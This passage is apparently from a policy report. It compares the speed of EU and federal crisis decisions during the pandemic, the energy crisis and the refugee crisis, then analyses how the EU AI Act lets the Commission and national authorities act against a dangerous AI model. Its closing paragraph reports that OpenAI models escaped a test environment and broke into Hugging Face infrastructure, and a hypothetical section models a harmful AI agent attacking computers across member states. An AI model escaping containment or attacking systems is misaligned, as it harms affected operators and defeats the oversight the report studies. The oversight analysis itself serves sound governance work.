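The dispute also held up other measures. On 24 November ministers agreed on the content of a regulation for buying gas jointly, but supporters of the cap refused to adopt it until the cap was agreed too. The Council adopted the regulation 25 days later. The first joint purchase came in May 2023, after the winter. Scharpf expected governments to link issues like this when they bargain, and here they did so even though no single government had a veto.

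### What the fast cases had in common

Four features might explain why some decisions came quickly. The table lists them alongside the results. The ratings for speed and quality are rough, and reasonable people could put some of them one step higher or lower.

| Case | Legal basis ready | Majority enough | Interests aligned | Resources held centrally | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
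| Equipment for Italy | Yes | No vote needed | No | No | Slow | Poor, then better |
| Travel in the pandemic | No | Yes | Only by 2021 | No | Very slow | Poor, then good |
| Vaccines | No | No | Yes | Partly | Fairly slow | Good, with weak contracts |
| Protection for Ukrainians | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Fast | Good |
| Gas savings | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Fairly fast | Probably good |
| Gas price cap | Yes | Yes | No | No | Slow | Never put to the test |
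| Oil embargo | Yes | No | No | No | Slow | Good, with an exemption |
| Refugee relocation | Yes | Yes | No | No | Slow, with a quick vote | Poor |

Aligned interests fit the results best. Governments mostly wanted the same thing in the two fastest decisions, and the relocation scheme shows that a vote achieves little when they don't. This explanation risks being circular, since it's easy to say afterwards that governments which agreed must have had similar interests. The test is fair only if someone could have predicted the agreement in advance. For temporary protection, they could have done so by asking which governments would be worse off with the decision than without it.

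The EU seems to need a legal basis to act quickly, but having one is not enough. Both cases without a legal basis were slow, and so were four of the six with one. Majority voting probably helped with gas savings but made no visible difference to the price cap.

We can learn little about centrally held resources from these cases, because the EU hardly held any, but other decisions from the same period are more informative. On the evening of 18 March 2020, the ECB announced €750 billion of bond purchases, which it could pay for itself. Boin and Rhinard found signs that the EU responded to the pandemic faster and more strongly where it had more legal power, acting quickly on borders, trade and foreign aid and more slowly on health. The EU shipped protective equipment to China in early February, weeks before it could find any for Italy. Bellenghi and colleagues, citing work by the lawyer Federica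 Velli, report a similar pattern in joint purchasing. The Commission negotiated vaccine contracts for governments and hired service providers to pool gas orders, but in defence, where it has the least power, it mainly offered money to groups of governments that did the buying.

Central resources and aligned interests are hard to separate, however. Governments give the EU powers mostly where they expect to agree.

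### Where the trap didn't hold

In these years, the EU quickly made several decisions that needed every government's consent. This suggests that the joint-decision trap, in which such a requirement makes decisions slow or poor, is weaker than Scharpf's early work implies. The EU froze Vladimir Putin's assets on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, and banned Russian coal on 8 April, three days after the Commission proposed it. But Hungary used the unanimity requirement to hold up the oil embargo a few weeks later. So the requirement lets any government block a decision, and whether one does depends on what it stands to lose.

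The pandemic recovery fund is a harder test, because it involved joint debt and large transfers between countries, which governments had refused for a decade. The Commission proposed €750 billion on 27 May 2020, and all 27 leaders agreed 55 days later, on 21 July, after four days of talks. The deal was a textbook case of bargaining with side payments: the Netherlands, Austria, Denmark and Sweden got larger budget rebates and a cut in the grants from €500 billion to €390 billion. Every national parliament then had to ratify the borrowing, which took until May 2021. By mid-2024 the EU had paid out under half of the grants and under a quarter of the loans, according to ECFR. The trap seems to have slowed the fund's implementation rather than the decision to create it.

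Asylum policy before 2015 fits the theory much better. In 2008 the Commission proposed a way to suspend transfers of asylum seekers to an overburdened country, but the Council couldn't agree, and the Commission left the idea out of its new proposal in 2011. IFAIR's *Is the EU asylum policy caught in a “Joint-Decision Trap”?*, a student essay by Anna Oechslen, tests Scharpf's theory on this case and finds partial support. Countries with many applicants, such as Malta and Greece, wanted the change and Germany opposed it. But Austria, which also had more applicants than average, sided with Germany, so governments weren't simply voting to receive fewer people. The EU therefore entered 2015 without a tool it had failed to adopt seven years earlier, when agreement would have been much easier.

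The trap describes calm periods better than the first weeks of a shock, when the consequences of doing nothing suddenly get worse. This is somewhat reassuring for a sudden AI crisis, but much less so for a slow one, in which a dangerous capability spreads over months and doing nothing still looks tolerable to several governments.

### How far eight cases can be trusted

Eight cases are far too few to test four features properly. Protection for Ukrainians and refugee relocation differ in the law used, the people involved, the war and the public mood, and even careful reading cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

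The cases are also well known because they became crises, so the list leaves out most problems that officials contained early. The overnight sale of Banco Popular in 2017, for example, was over before most people had heard of it. Counting a few such successes would make delegated powers look considerably better. The list also leaves out problems that the EU never took up, and including those would make the record look worse.

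The most serious limitation of these cases as evidence about AI is that the crises moved over weeks or months. Even the fastest decision came on day 8. Over eight days, harm that doubles every three days grows about sixfold, and harm that doubles daily grows 256-fold. A response that took 51 days, as the agreement on gas savings did, would be useless at either rate. The eight cases are reasonable evidence about a crisis that builds slowly. For one that unfolds in hours, they mainly suggest that a decision by ministers can't be the first response.

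### Three readings of the record

Researchers who study the same crisis often reach opposite verdicts. Boin and Rhinard list accounts of the pandemic and earlier crises that range from praise for the EU's speed to claims of disintegration and outright failure. The verdict depends heavily on when the assessment ends, because member states were closing borders and hoarding masks in mid-March 2020 but by July had agreed to the largest joint borrowing in the EU's history.

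The most modest reading is that the EU muddles through, adapting whatever rules and money it has one step at a time, without a plan. This fits 2020 very well, since the vaccine purchases, for example, rested on an emergency regulation that the Council wrote in 2016 for refugees in Greece. It also fits ECFR's complaint that the EU improvised a common response too slowly. Boin and Rhinard think more highly of the improvisation.

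In *Failing Forward?* (2016), Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier treat the euro crisis as less of an accident. They argue that governments with different preferences agree only on the minimum needed, which leaves institutions incomplete. The gaps help to cause the next crisis, and governments respond with another partial step, so the EU integrates further through repeated failures. The aftermath of 2020 seems to fit this pattern. Italy's unanswered request led to a common medical reserve, and the closed borders led to the internal market emergency law, which is also partial because it barely binds companies.

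The theory works less well for refugees. After relocation failed, governments took until 2024 to agree on a new system for sharing responsibility, and it lets them pay instead of taking people in. This could be called a partial step forward or a retreat from what the Council voted for in 2015. The theory's main weakness is that almost any outcome short of collapse can count as "failing" and almost any later reform as "forward", so it is hard to say what evidence would contradict it. It also gives no reason to expect the next reform to arrive before the next crisis.

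On the third reading, emergency measures mostly buy time. The phrase comes from the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck, whose *Buying Time* (2014) argued that rich democracies had spent decades using inflation, public debt and private credit to postpone a conflict between markets and voters. He meant it as a criticism, and of much more than EU crisis management, but buying time is sometimes what an emergency measure should do. The gas savings helped Europe get through one winter, during which Germany opened its first terminal for importing liquefied gas, ten months after the invasion. Temporary protection also bought time, but governments still hadn't agreed what would replace it when the Commission proposed the fourth year in 2024.

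## How other federations shared emergency power

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best available comparison of how federations divide power in an emergency, because dozens of countries faced the same virus within weeks of each other in the spring of 2020. Switzerland had already divided power by law, while German leaders negotiated the division during the crisis. Australia's leaders created a new body in a weekend, and India's central government decided alone.

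### Switzerland: three legal situations

The Swiss Epidemics Act, in force since 2016, distinguishes three situations. In the *normal situation*, the 26 cantons run disease control. In a *special situation*, the Federal Council (the seven-member national government) can order certain measures, such as closing schools or banning events, after consulting the cantons. In an *extraordinary situation*, it can order any measures it thinks necessary, anywhere in the country. The Federal Council decides which situation applies, so no canton can veto a shift to federal control.

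Switzerland confirmed its first case on 25 February 2020. Three days later the Federal Council declared a special situation and banned events of more than 1,000 people. On 16 March it declared an extraordinary situation and closed restaurants and most shops from midnight. The declaration also barred cantons from imposing stricter measures than the federal government. Uri told people over 65 to stay at home, then withdrew the order within days because cantons no longer had that power. Ticino, on the Italian border, closed factories and building sites anyway, and on 27 March the Federal Council changed its rules to allow this.

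The failure came after the Federal Council downgraded the emergency to a special situation on 19 June. The federal government and the cantons could now both act, and when infections surged in October each had reasons to wait for the other. One reason was that a government that closed businesses came under pressure to compensate them. On 28 October the Federal Council closed nightclubs and limited events to 50 people, but left most other closures to the cantons. Geneva, then among the worst-hit places in Europe, shut its restaurants and non-essential shops on 2 November, while much of German-speaking Switzerland stayed open.

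In early December the Federal Council proposed stricter national rules at short notice. This angered the French-speaking cantons, which had brought their infections down and were about to reopen restaurants. Restaurants closed in most of the country on 22 December, 55 days after the October measures. Many more people died in the second wave than in the first.

*Future Strategic Priorities of the Swiss Decentralized Healthcare System* recognises that cantons can fit measures to local needs, but concludes that a cross-border threat needs a standard national response. Swiss law allowed for one. Its weak point was the middle stage, when the federal government could act but could also reasonably expect the cantons to act instead.

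### Germany: a conference without legal power

In Germany, the Länder (states) are responsible for disease control. A federal statute gave the health minister extra powers in the pandemic, but according to *COVID-19 and Territorial Policy Dynamics in Western Europe*, the federal government avoided acting unilaterally and mediated among the 16 Länder, which carried out the measures. *Crisis management in federal states* (Schnabel, Freiburghaus and Hegele 2022) describes councils of governments as the main place where federations coordinated. In Germany this was the conference of Länder premiers, which met with Chancellor Angela Merkel. Its agreements took legal effect in each Land only when that Land wrote them into its own decree.

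The conference worked well at first. On 22 March 2020 the leaders agreed nationwide limits on meeting other people, two days after Bavaria had announced stricter rules. When cases fell, the individual Länder became mainly responsible for easing restrictions and tightening them again (Pelowski 2021, *Did Federalism Impact the Capacity for Public Health Policy Response to COVID-19?*).

A year later the conference was struggling. On 3 March 2021 the leaders agreed to reopen parts of public life, with an "emergency brake" to restore restrictions in any district with more than 100 new infections per 100,000 people in a week. Several Länder then applied the brake loosely or not at all. The leaders met again on 22 March, and early the next morning they announced that the country would close for five days over Easter. Nobody had worked out whether employers had to pay wages for the two extra days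 off, or how food deliveries would continue. Merkel withdrew the plan about a day and a half later and said the mistake was hers alone.

The federal government then wrote the brake into federal law. The cabinet approved the bill on 13 April and the law took effect on 23 April. The Bundesrat could have delayed it, but let it through despite angry speeches by premiers. Once a district had been above 100 for three days in a row, a night curfew and limits on private meetings automatically applied there two days later. The law expired on 30 June, and the Constitutional Court upheld its main restrictions that November.

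Ten days is fast for a law, but the leaders had agreed on the same threshold 51 days before it became binding. New infections peaked within days of the law taking effect. That was too soon for the law to have caused much of the fall that followed, although people may have become more careful while parliament debated it.

The brake worked like the circuit-breakers that Gruetzemacher recommends for AI accidents. But it depended on infection counts that local health offices collected themselves, whereas AI developers hold most of the data on AI incidents.

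### Australia: a weekly meeting of leaders

On 13 March 2020 Prime Minister Scott Morrison and the leaders of Australia's six states and two territories agreed to form a National Cabinet, which met two days later. It had no legal powers. The leaders decided by consensus, and each then used their own government's laws to carry out the decisions. They could also act without the others' agreement. Victoria and New South Wales moved to close schools while Morrison wanted them open, and several states closed their borders to other Australians.

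The arrangement was very fast because everyone in the meeting could commit their own government. On 27 March the leaders decided to require returning travellers to spend 14 days in a hotel, starting at the end of the following day. Victoria had roughly 36 hours to set up its hotel quarantine, which used private security guards. The virus spread from two hotels in Melbourne, and the wave that followed caused more than 18,000 infections and nearly 800 deaths. The public inquiry could not establish who had decided to use private guards.

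New South Wales had put police in charge of its quarantine hotels and avoided a comparable outbreak. On 8 July it closed its border with Victoria for the first time in a century, and most of the damage stayed in Victoria.

Lecours, Béland and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Intergovernmental Conflict in the COVID-19 Crisis*, found less immediate conflict between levels of government in Australia and Canada than in the United States. They examined three possible reasons: parliamentary government, ties between national and regional parties, and the strength of existing arrangements between governments. A country that copied Australia's National Cabinet without these features might benefit less from it. The National Cabinet was also hard to hold to account because the federal government kept its papers secret as cabinet documents until August 2021, when a federal judge ruled that it was not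 a committee of the cabinet.

### India: four hours' notice

At 8 p.m. on 24 March 2020, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that India's 1.4 billion people would be under lockdown from midnight. The states are normally responsible for health, and most had already imposed restrictions. But the Disaster Management Act of 2005 let the central government issue orders that bound all of them.

India imposed its national COVID-19 lockdown early, in March 2020, when it had only about 500 confirmed cases, but it prepared badly. Millions of people who had moved to the cities for work lost their income overnight. There were no trains or buses to take them home, and many walked hundreds of kilometres. The government announced an aid package two days after the lockdown began, but did not run the first special trains for migrant workers until 1 May, 37 days into the lockdown. It later told parliament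 that more than ten million migrant workers had returned home and that it had no figures on how many had died on the way.

The lockdown did slow the virus, but India had over 180,000 confirmed cases by the end of May. Shafi and Mallinson note in *Policy performance in crisis* (2025), citing other researchers, that the uniform policy was a heavy financial burden on states with few infections and little money. State governments would have known which workers were about to be stranded, and consulting the states would have taken a day or two. Cases were doubling about every four days, so waiting two days would have meant roughly 40% more cases, but India had very few cases when the lockdown began.

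### Were federations slower?

The four countries ordered their main nationwide restrictions within nine days of each other, but at very different points in their epidemics. The case numbers are approximate, and India tested so little that its true figure was certainly higher.

| Country | Order | Who had to agree | Confirmed cases | Cases per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Closure of restaurants and shops, 16 March 2020 | Federal Council | 2,200 | 250 |
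| Germany | Limits on meeting people, 22 March 2020 | Chancellor and 16 premiers | 18,600 | 220 |
| Australia | Closure of pubs, gyms and cinemas, 22 March 2020 | Prime minister and eight other leaders | 1,100 | 40 |
| India | National lockdown, 24 March 2020 | Central government | 500 | Under 1 |

The central government decided alone in both Switzerland and India, yet Switzerland acted at the highest level of infection and India at the lowest. The number of consents required explains little about when these countries acted. Larger comparisons have tried to isolate the effect of federalism, but their results conflict.

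*Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences* (Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit, 2021) compares how many confirmed cases up to 31 European countries had when they announced national school closures and a national lockdown, using data until 1 April 2020. Federal countries and countries with powerful regions had more cases when they acted, which means they reacted later. The link was clearer for regional power than for formal federalism. Coalition governments and second chambers of parliament made no visible difference, perhaps because most governments quickly concentrated power in the executive. Governments could sideline parliaments more easily than regions, which fits the joint-decision trap.

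But the sample had only four federations: Austria, Belgium, Germany and Switzerland. All four are rich and well governed, and the same study found that such countries reacted later. A government effectiveness score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly three times as many cases when schools closed. Toshkov and colleagues suspect that capable governments were overconfident. The study mostly tested one factor at a time, controlling only for population, so the apparent effect of federalism may partly be an effect of overconfidence. Toshkov and colleagues present their results as associations, not causes.

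Förtsch and Knoll (2020), in *Wer macht den Anfang?*, compared 49 democracies by the number of days between the first confirmed case and the national closure of schools. Before any adjustment, countries that scored ten points higher on a 30-point scale of decentralisation closed schools about ten days later on average. After they controlled for when the virus arrived, how fast it spread, population, wealth, urbanisation and the quality of health care, the difference shrank to less than a day and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They found the same for other measures, such as travel controls and business closures.

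Other researchers found the opposite of Toshkov and colleagues. Bel, Gasulla and Mazaira‐Font (2021), in *The Effect of Health and Economic Costs on Governments’ Policy Responses*, measured cases per million when 36 mostly rich countries began their first strict measures, and found that federal countries reacted earlier than unitary ones. Shvetsova, Zhirnov and colleagues (2020), in *Institutional Origins of Protective COVID-19 Public Health Policy Responses*, collected data on measures taken at every level of government in 64 countries between January and May 2020, and found that federalism had a positive, though uneven, effect.

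Much of this disagreement probably comes from what each study counted as a response. The studies by Toshkov and colleagues and by Förtsch and Knoll counted only national measures, and found federations slower or no different. The two studies that found federations faster also counted measures that covered only part of a country. Bavaria's order of 20 March 2020 counts only under the second method, where it could make Germany look quick while most Germans were still free to meet. The samples and control variables differ too, so four studies can't settle the matter.

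Speed is also only part of a good response. Shafi and Mallinson compared cases and deaths across 80 countries in 2020 and concluded that federations did worse, with an average of 69.2 deaths per thousand people against 4.5 elsewhere. These figures can't be rates, because the American one, 351 per thousand, would mean that a third of the population had died. They seem to be total deaths in thousands. The American figure matches the country's total of about 350,000, and the Brazilian and Indian figures match their totals too. The comparison therefore seems to show mainly that federations tend to be large countries.

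*Multilevel governance and responses to the COVID-19 pandemic*, a 2023 review of this research by Carrol, Brummel and colleagues, reached no definitive conclusion, largely because most studies compare federations with other federations. Toubeau, in *The responses of multi-level states to the crisis of Covid-19*, points out that formal design alone can't explain what happened, since federal Switzerland centralised much as unitary France did. How well governments coordinated may matter more. Guderjan, Koelling and Schnabel found no general advantage for closely coordinated measures, but in decentralised countries weak coordination was associated with less successful responses.

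### The case for acting in parallel

There is a serious argument that federations should respond better than unitary states. Their members can act without waiting for the centre, one member's mistake does limited damage, and the others can copy whatever works. Shvetsova, Zhirnov and colleagues (2020), in *Constitutional and Institutional Structural Determinants of Policy Responsiveness*, turned the first part into a simple model. Suppose a threat is real, and each government independently misses the warning with probability ε. If m governments have the power to protect a particular person, the chance that at least one of them does so is

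1 − ε^m

If ε is 0.3, a person is protected 70% of the time in a unitary state, and 91% of the time where both a regional and a national government could act. Because m includes only governments with authority over that person, Germany's other 15 Länder help a Bavarian only in a second step, when governments that missed the warning see others acting and follow them.

The paper's example is the United States and Britain in early 2020, when both leaders played down Covid-19. British policy largely followed the prime minister's view, while American states and public agencies took strong measures despite the president's view.

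The model leaves out false alarms, which become more likely as more governments are able to act. It also assumes that each measure affects only people in the government's own territory. This was roughly true of stay-at-home orders, although Rozell and Wilcox stress in *Federalism in a Time of Plague* that people and viruses cross regional borders, so controlling contagion takes a lot of national coordination. The assumption often fails completely for software.

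Suppose copies of a harmful AI agent are running in all 27 EU countries, and a copy in any one of them can attack computers in all the others. People are then safe only if every government acts. If each one misses the warning or fails to act with a probability of 0.1, the chance that all 27 succeed is

0.9^27 ≈ 0.06

If any one government could stop the agent everywhere by acting alone, the same 27 governments would almost certainly succeed. A single action is sometimes enough, as when one researcher stopped WannaCry by registering a domain name. It can also be enough when an AI system runs only on its developer's servers, but then the order usually has to come from a government with authority over the developer. The other governments can help by watching for trouble and warning that government, but they can't act in its place.

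One late or mistaken report from a developer would mislead every government, so their errors wouldn't be independent. Having more governments watch for a crisis helps more when each has its own evidence, such as attacks on local networks. Swiss cantons had this kind of evidence because each could count the patients in its own hospitals.

A government that bans a harmless AI system mainly hurts its own residents, so one member acting on weak evidence does less damage. Leaving a dangerous system running, however, can hurt everyone. New South Wales could protect itself from Victoria's mistake by stopping cars at the border, but governments can't stop network traffic the same way. Countries can block some of it, though attackers can route around the block through a third country.

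Countries also need time to learn from one another's results. Italy announced its national lockdown on 9 March 2020. Spain followed after five days, France after seven and Britain after 14. With cases doubling every three days, the British delay allowed about a 25-fold increase. If software spreads as fast as WannaCry did, the harm will be done before anyone can compare results. Defences can spread faster against software than against a virus, because an authority that finds a working patch or a way to detect the attack can send it to every other country within minutes. However, the legal order to use it takes longer.

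The argument for parallel action is much stronger when a dangerous capability spreads over months. Any member can try a restriction without waiting for all 27 to consent, and the others can see whether it works and what its drawbacks are. This approach works only until the developer publishes the model's weights.

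## What EU law lets each level do about a dangerous AI model

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, mainly determines whether one EU government can act against a dangerous AI model while the others hesitate. It divides enforcement between the Commission and national authorities. The Act has come into force in stages, so some of the powers that would matter most in an emergency are only four months old. Ministers never vote on individual models, because lawmakers delegated those decisions in advance.

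### Who supervises what

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A *general-purpose AI model* is the trained network, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models. An *AI system* is something people use, such as a chatbot or software that screens job applicants, and it may run on a general-purpose model. The Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules for models, while national market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules for systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, describes this arrangement as a hybrid.

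The Act imposes extra duties for some models and systems. *Systemic-risk models* are general-purpose models about as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can add others. *High-risk systems* are those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, policing or running a power grid, or as safety parts in regulated products.

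In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the digital omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office sole charge of systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and of systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore now supervises ChatGPT and the Gemini app. National authorities still supervise systems for critical infrastructure, regulated products, policing, border control, banks and courts. They also supervise outside organisations that use a system, so a Dutch authority can check on a hospital that uses such a chatbot but not on the company that makes it.

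### Two duties to report

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has required providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but the voluntary code of practice sets limits that depend on the harm. It allows two days for harm to critical infrastructure, five for cybersecurity breaches (including the theft of a model's weights), ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Meta had not signed the code by May 2026, so it was bound only by the vaguer wording of the Act.

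The provider of a high-risk system reports an incident to the national authority where it occurred. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives a limit of 15 days in general, ten for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The time runs from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The provider can send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must tell the Commission immediately. If the provider took the full 15 days and the authority the full seven, harm that doubles every three days would grow about 160-fold over those 22 days.

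Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably covers almost nothing yet. The omnibus postponed the rules that define a high-risk system to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems in regulated products. It's hard to see how a company can have a high-risk provider's duties before the law classifies any system as high-risk. Even after those dates, the Act will mostly exclude systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly.

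Incidents in critical infrastructure may not take this route. The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft would limit AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights in sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as NIS2. A power company would then report an AI-related failure through the cybersecurity reporting chain. This would be faster, because NIS2 requires a first warning within 24 hours, but the officials who receive the report may not think to ask whether an AI system caused the failure.

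Both duties define a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that there is no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in ways nobody intended but does no concrete damage. Warnings of these near misses would give the AI Office the most time to respond.

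A report can also go to too few people. When a provider that the AI Office supervises reports an incident with a high-risk system, the AI Office must pass the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. For an American company with its European office in Dublin, that country is Ireland, even if the harm occurred in Poland.

### What the Commission can demand from a model's provider

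Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can send the AI Office a formal alert, but a 2025 implementing regulation requires a simple majority of the panel to agree first. If each expert took three days on average to agree, as in the earlier illustration with governments, the panel would reach its majority of 31 after about 2.2 days. The AI Office can also open a case without waiting for an alert.

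The Commission can first send a *request for information*, a formal demand for documents or answers, under Article 91. The Act sets no minimum deadline, so the Commission could ask for answers the same day. If the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 and demand access to it, including its source code. It must first consult the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, but the Board's opinion isn't binding.

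National governments have more influence over how evaluations work in general. The Commission must set the detailed arrangements in implementing acts, which a committee of national officials votes on. This joint decision settles the procedure for all cases, so it doesn't have to slow down any particular one.

The strongest powers are in Article 93 of the AI Act. The Commission can tell a provider to meet its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation. It can require measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has already raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The article doesn't mention an evaluation as a condition for this last power.

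Read literally, EU law lets the Commission pull a model off the market sooner than it can order a safety fix. Judges would probably still want evidence that withdrawing the model was proportionate, and the obvious way to get it is to evaluate the model. But in an emergency the Commission could argue that the provider's own incident report was enough.

Although the article calls these measures "requests", a provider that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the fine could exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission can't switch a model off itself, so these measures work only if the provider complies.

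Providers also have a right to be heard before the Commission orders a measure. An older EU law on product checks, which the AI Act also applies to models, normally gives them at least ten working days, but it lets an authority act first and hear the company afterwards if the matter is urgent. The Commission can also talk to the provider informally before any of these steps and make the provider's promises legally binding. In an emergency, talking may be the quickest route, because a company that agrees there is a problem can restrict its model within minutes.

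Suppose a provider reports a serious cybersecurity breach on day 5, the last day the code allows. The Commission gives it a day to answer questions and orders it to restrict the model the day after that, on day 7. No public authority knows about the breach for the first five days. If the provider had reported on day 1, the order would have come on day 3, and harm that doubles every three days would have been 60% smaller by the time of the order.

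A more cautious Commission might allow two weeks for documents, a month for an evaluation and ten working days for the hearing. The order would then come on about day 63. The Commission would not need any government's consent for these steps, so the extra eight weeks would be its own choice.

### The AI Office's powers over systems

The omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over the AI systems it supervises than it has over models. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and order it to keep data they may need later. If a company doesn't comply with an order, the AI Office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. For models, the Act provides for fines but not for daily penalties or inspections.

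The AI Office must notify a country's national authority before it bans or recalls a system there, but it doesn't need that authority's agreement. National bodies have a larger role when officials need to enter a company's premises. An inspection may need a warrant from a national judge, who can check that the inspection isn't arbitrary or excessive but can't review whether it is necessary. If the company resists, the AI Office depends on national authorities, and the police if needed, to get in.

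These tools are of limited use against a dangerous chatbot, because the AI Office normally has to find that the system breaks a rule. An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system, though it must follow the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules. A chatbot that helps someone plan a cyberattack may break neither, in which case the AI Office would have to act against the underlying model.

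### What a national authority can do alone

For systems that remain under national supervision, a single authority can act on its own. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces the full procedure, Article 79. An authority that thinks a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates it. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can ban the system from its national market and notify the Commission and the other member states.

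After one country bans a system, the other governments and the Commission have three months to object. If nobody does, the law treats the ban as justified. If someone objects, the Commission has to decide within six months of the notification. If it upholds the ban, every member state has to restrict the system. Otherwise, the first country has to lift its ban. For practices that the Act prohibits, these periods are 30 and 60 days.

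Unlike in a usual joint decision, the national measure comes first, and other governments' disagreement can at most lead the Commission to undo it. A country that acts alone on good evidence can therefore end up setting policy for all 27 member states, though perhaps half a year later. But this relies on the Commission to scrutinise national measures properly, which it didn't do with border checks in the pandemic.

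The grounds for such a ban are also narrow for now. Most of the requirements that a dangerous system might breach are for high-risk systems and don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, national authorities mainly have the transparency rules and the list of prohibited practices. Since 2 December 2026, that list has included offering, without reasonable safeguards, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The older law on product checks also lets authorities withdraw a product that poses a serious risk if nothing else would remove the danger, but it is less clear how far this helps with an AI system that breaks no rule.

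A national authority has much less power over a system that comes under the AI Office. It can ask the AI Office to step in, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The authority has to send this request through its country's official contact point. All 27 countries had to name one by August 2025, but Marcelin found that the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of them in March 2026. An authority that is investigating a high-risk system and can't get information about the model inside it can also ask the AI Office for help. It should get an answer within 30 days, by which time harm that doubles every three days would have grown about a thousandfold.

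Member states now can't act alone against systems under the AI Office, which is the harsher default that Scharpf described. Before the omnibus, the AI Office could already supervise systems built on their provider's own model, but the law didn't explicitly give it sole authority to do so. Now a national authority that sees a danger in one of these systems has to persuade Brussels to act.

There are limited ways around this. The AI Act doesn't affect governments' powers over national security. Under NIS2, a country's authorities can give instructions to organisations in critical sectors, for example to disconnect an AI tool. Data protection authorities can also act if a system misuses personal data, as Italy's did against ChatGPT in 2023. None of these powers was written for dangerous models, so an authority would have to find one that fit the case.

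There is still a good case for centralising these decisions. Christoph notes that 27 data protection authorities have enforced EU privacy law slowly and unevenly, some with too few staff. If a system runs on its developer's own servers, one order from Brussels can also replace 27 national ones. The omnibus therefore lets the EU respond faster if the AI Office is willing to act, but it removes most of the backup if the office is unwilling.

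### Where governments' consent is needed

The table shows who decides at each point. It leaves out anything governments do outside the AI Act, such as adopting an emergency measure under Article 122.

| Step | Who decides | Role of member governments | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an incident with a systemic-risk model | Provider | None | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
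| Formal alert | Majority of the scientific panel | None | None |
| Request for information | Commission | The AI Board is informed | The Commission sets it |
| Evaluating a model | AI Office | The AI Board is consulted | The Commission sets it |
| Restricting or withdrawing a model | Commission | The AI Board is informed | Ten working days for a hearing, unless urgent |
| Banning a system that the AI Office supervises | AI Office | National authorities are notified | A "reasonable period" to comply |
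| Banning any other system | One national authority | Others can object afterwards | Up to 15 working days to comply, then three months for objections |

No step in the table needs a vote of governments. For the AI Act, the joint-decision trap mostly applied when governments and Parliament negotiated the rules, and it applies again whenever they have to change them. The omnibus took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to signature, even though most governments wanted it and a 2 August deadline added pressure to finish.

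### Where the delay would come from

If consent isn't the problem, finding out late probably is. That took up five of the seven days in the example above, even though the provider kept to the code, and the example didn't count any time before the provider noticed the breach.

Staffing is the next constraint. The unit that oversees systemic-risk models reportedly had 36 people in July 2026. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sickness. A permanent watch with three specialists on duty would therefore take 15 of the 36. The Act doesn't require such a watch.

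The omnibus addressed this by requiring that the AI Office receive "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". The money still depends on the EU budget, which governments and Parliament negotiate together. Joint decision-making therefore slows the response here only indirectly, through its effect on how many staff are available to respond. The omnibus also added to the office's work, because it must now supervise a large group of AI systems as well as the models.

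The importance of the headcount can be overstated, because in an emergency the developer's engineers would do most of the technical work, and the AI Office can call on the scientific panel and hire outside experts. But someone in Brussels still has to judge whether the developer's account is right. Access to the model is only useful to people who can test it quickly, and Christoph observes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

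The Commission's own caution could cause more delay than any of this. The closest precedent is its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023, within months of gaining its powers, but didn't fine the company until December 2025. This was ordinary enforcement rather than an emergency, but it took two years even though the Commission didn't need any government's vote.

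The need for joint decisions therefore isn't the main cause of delay for models that run on their provider's servers. It matters again once copies are running elsewhere, because the AI Act's rules for models don't cover a cloud company that only rents out the machines. To act against those copies, the Commission would need national authorities to use their own powers, or the Council to adopt a measure under Article 122.

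### Models that nobody has released

The hardest question about the Act's scope arose in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act required it to.

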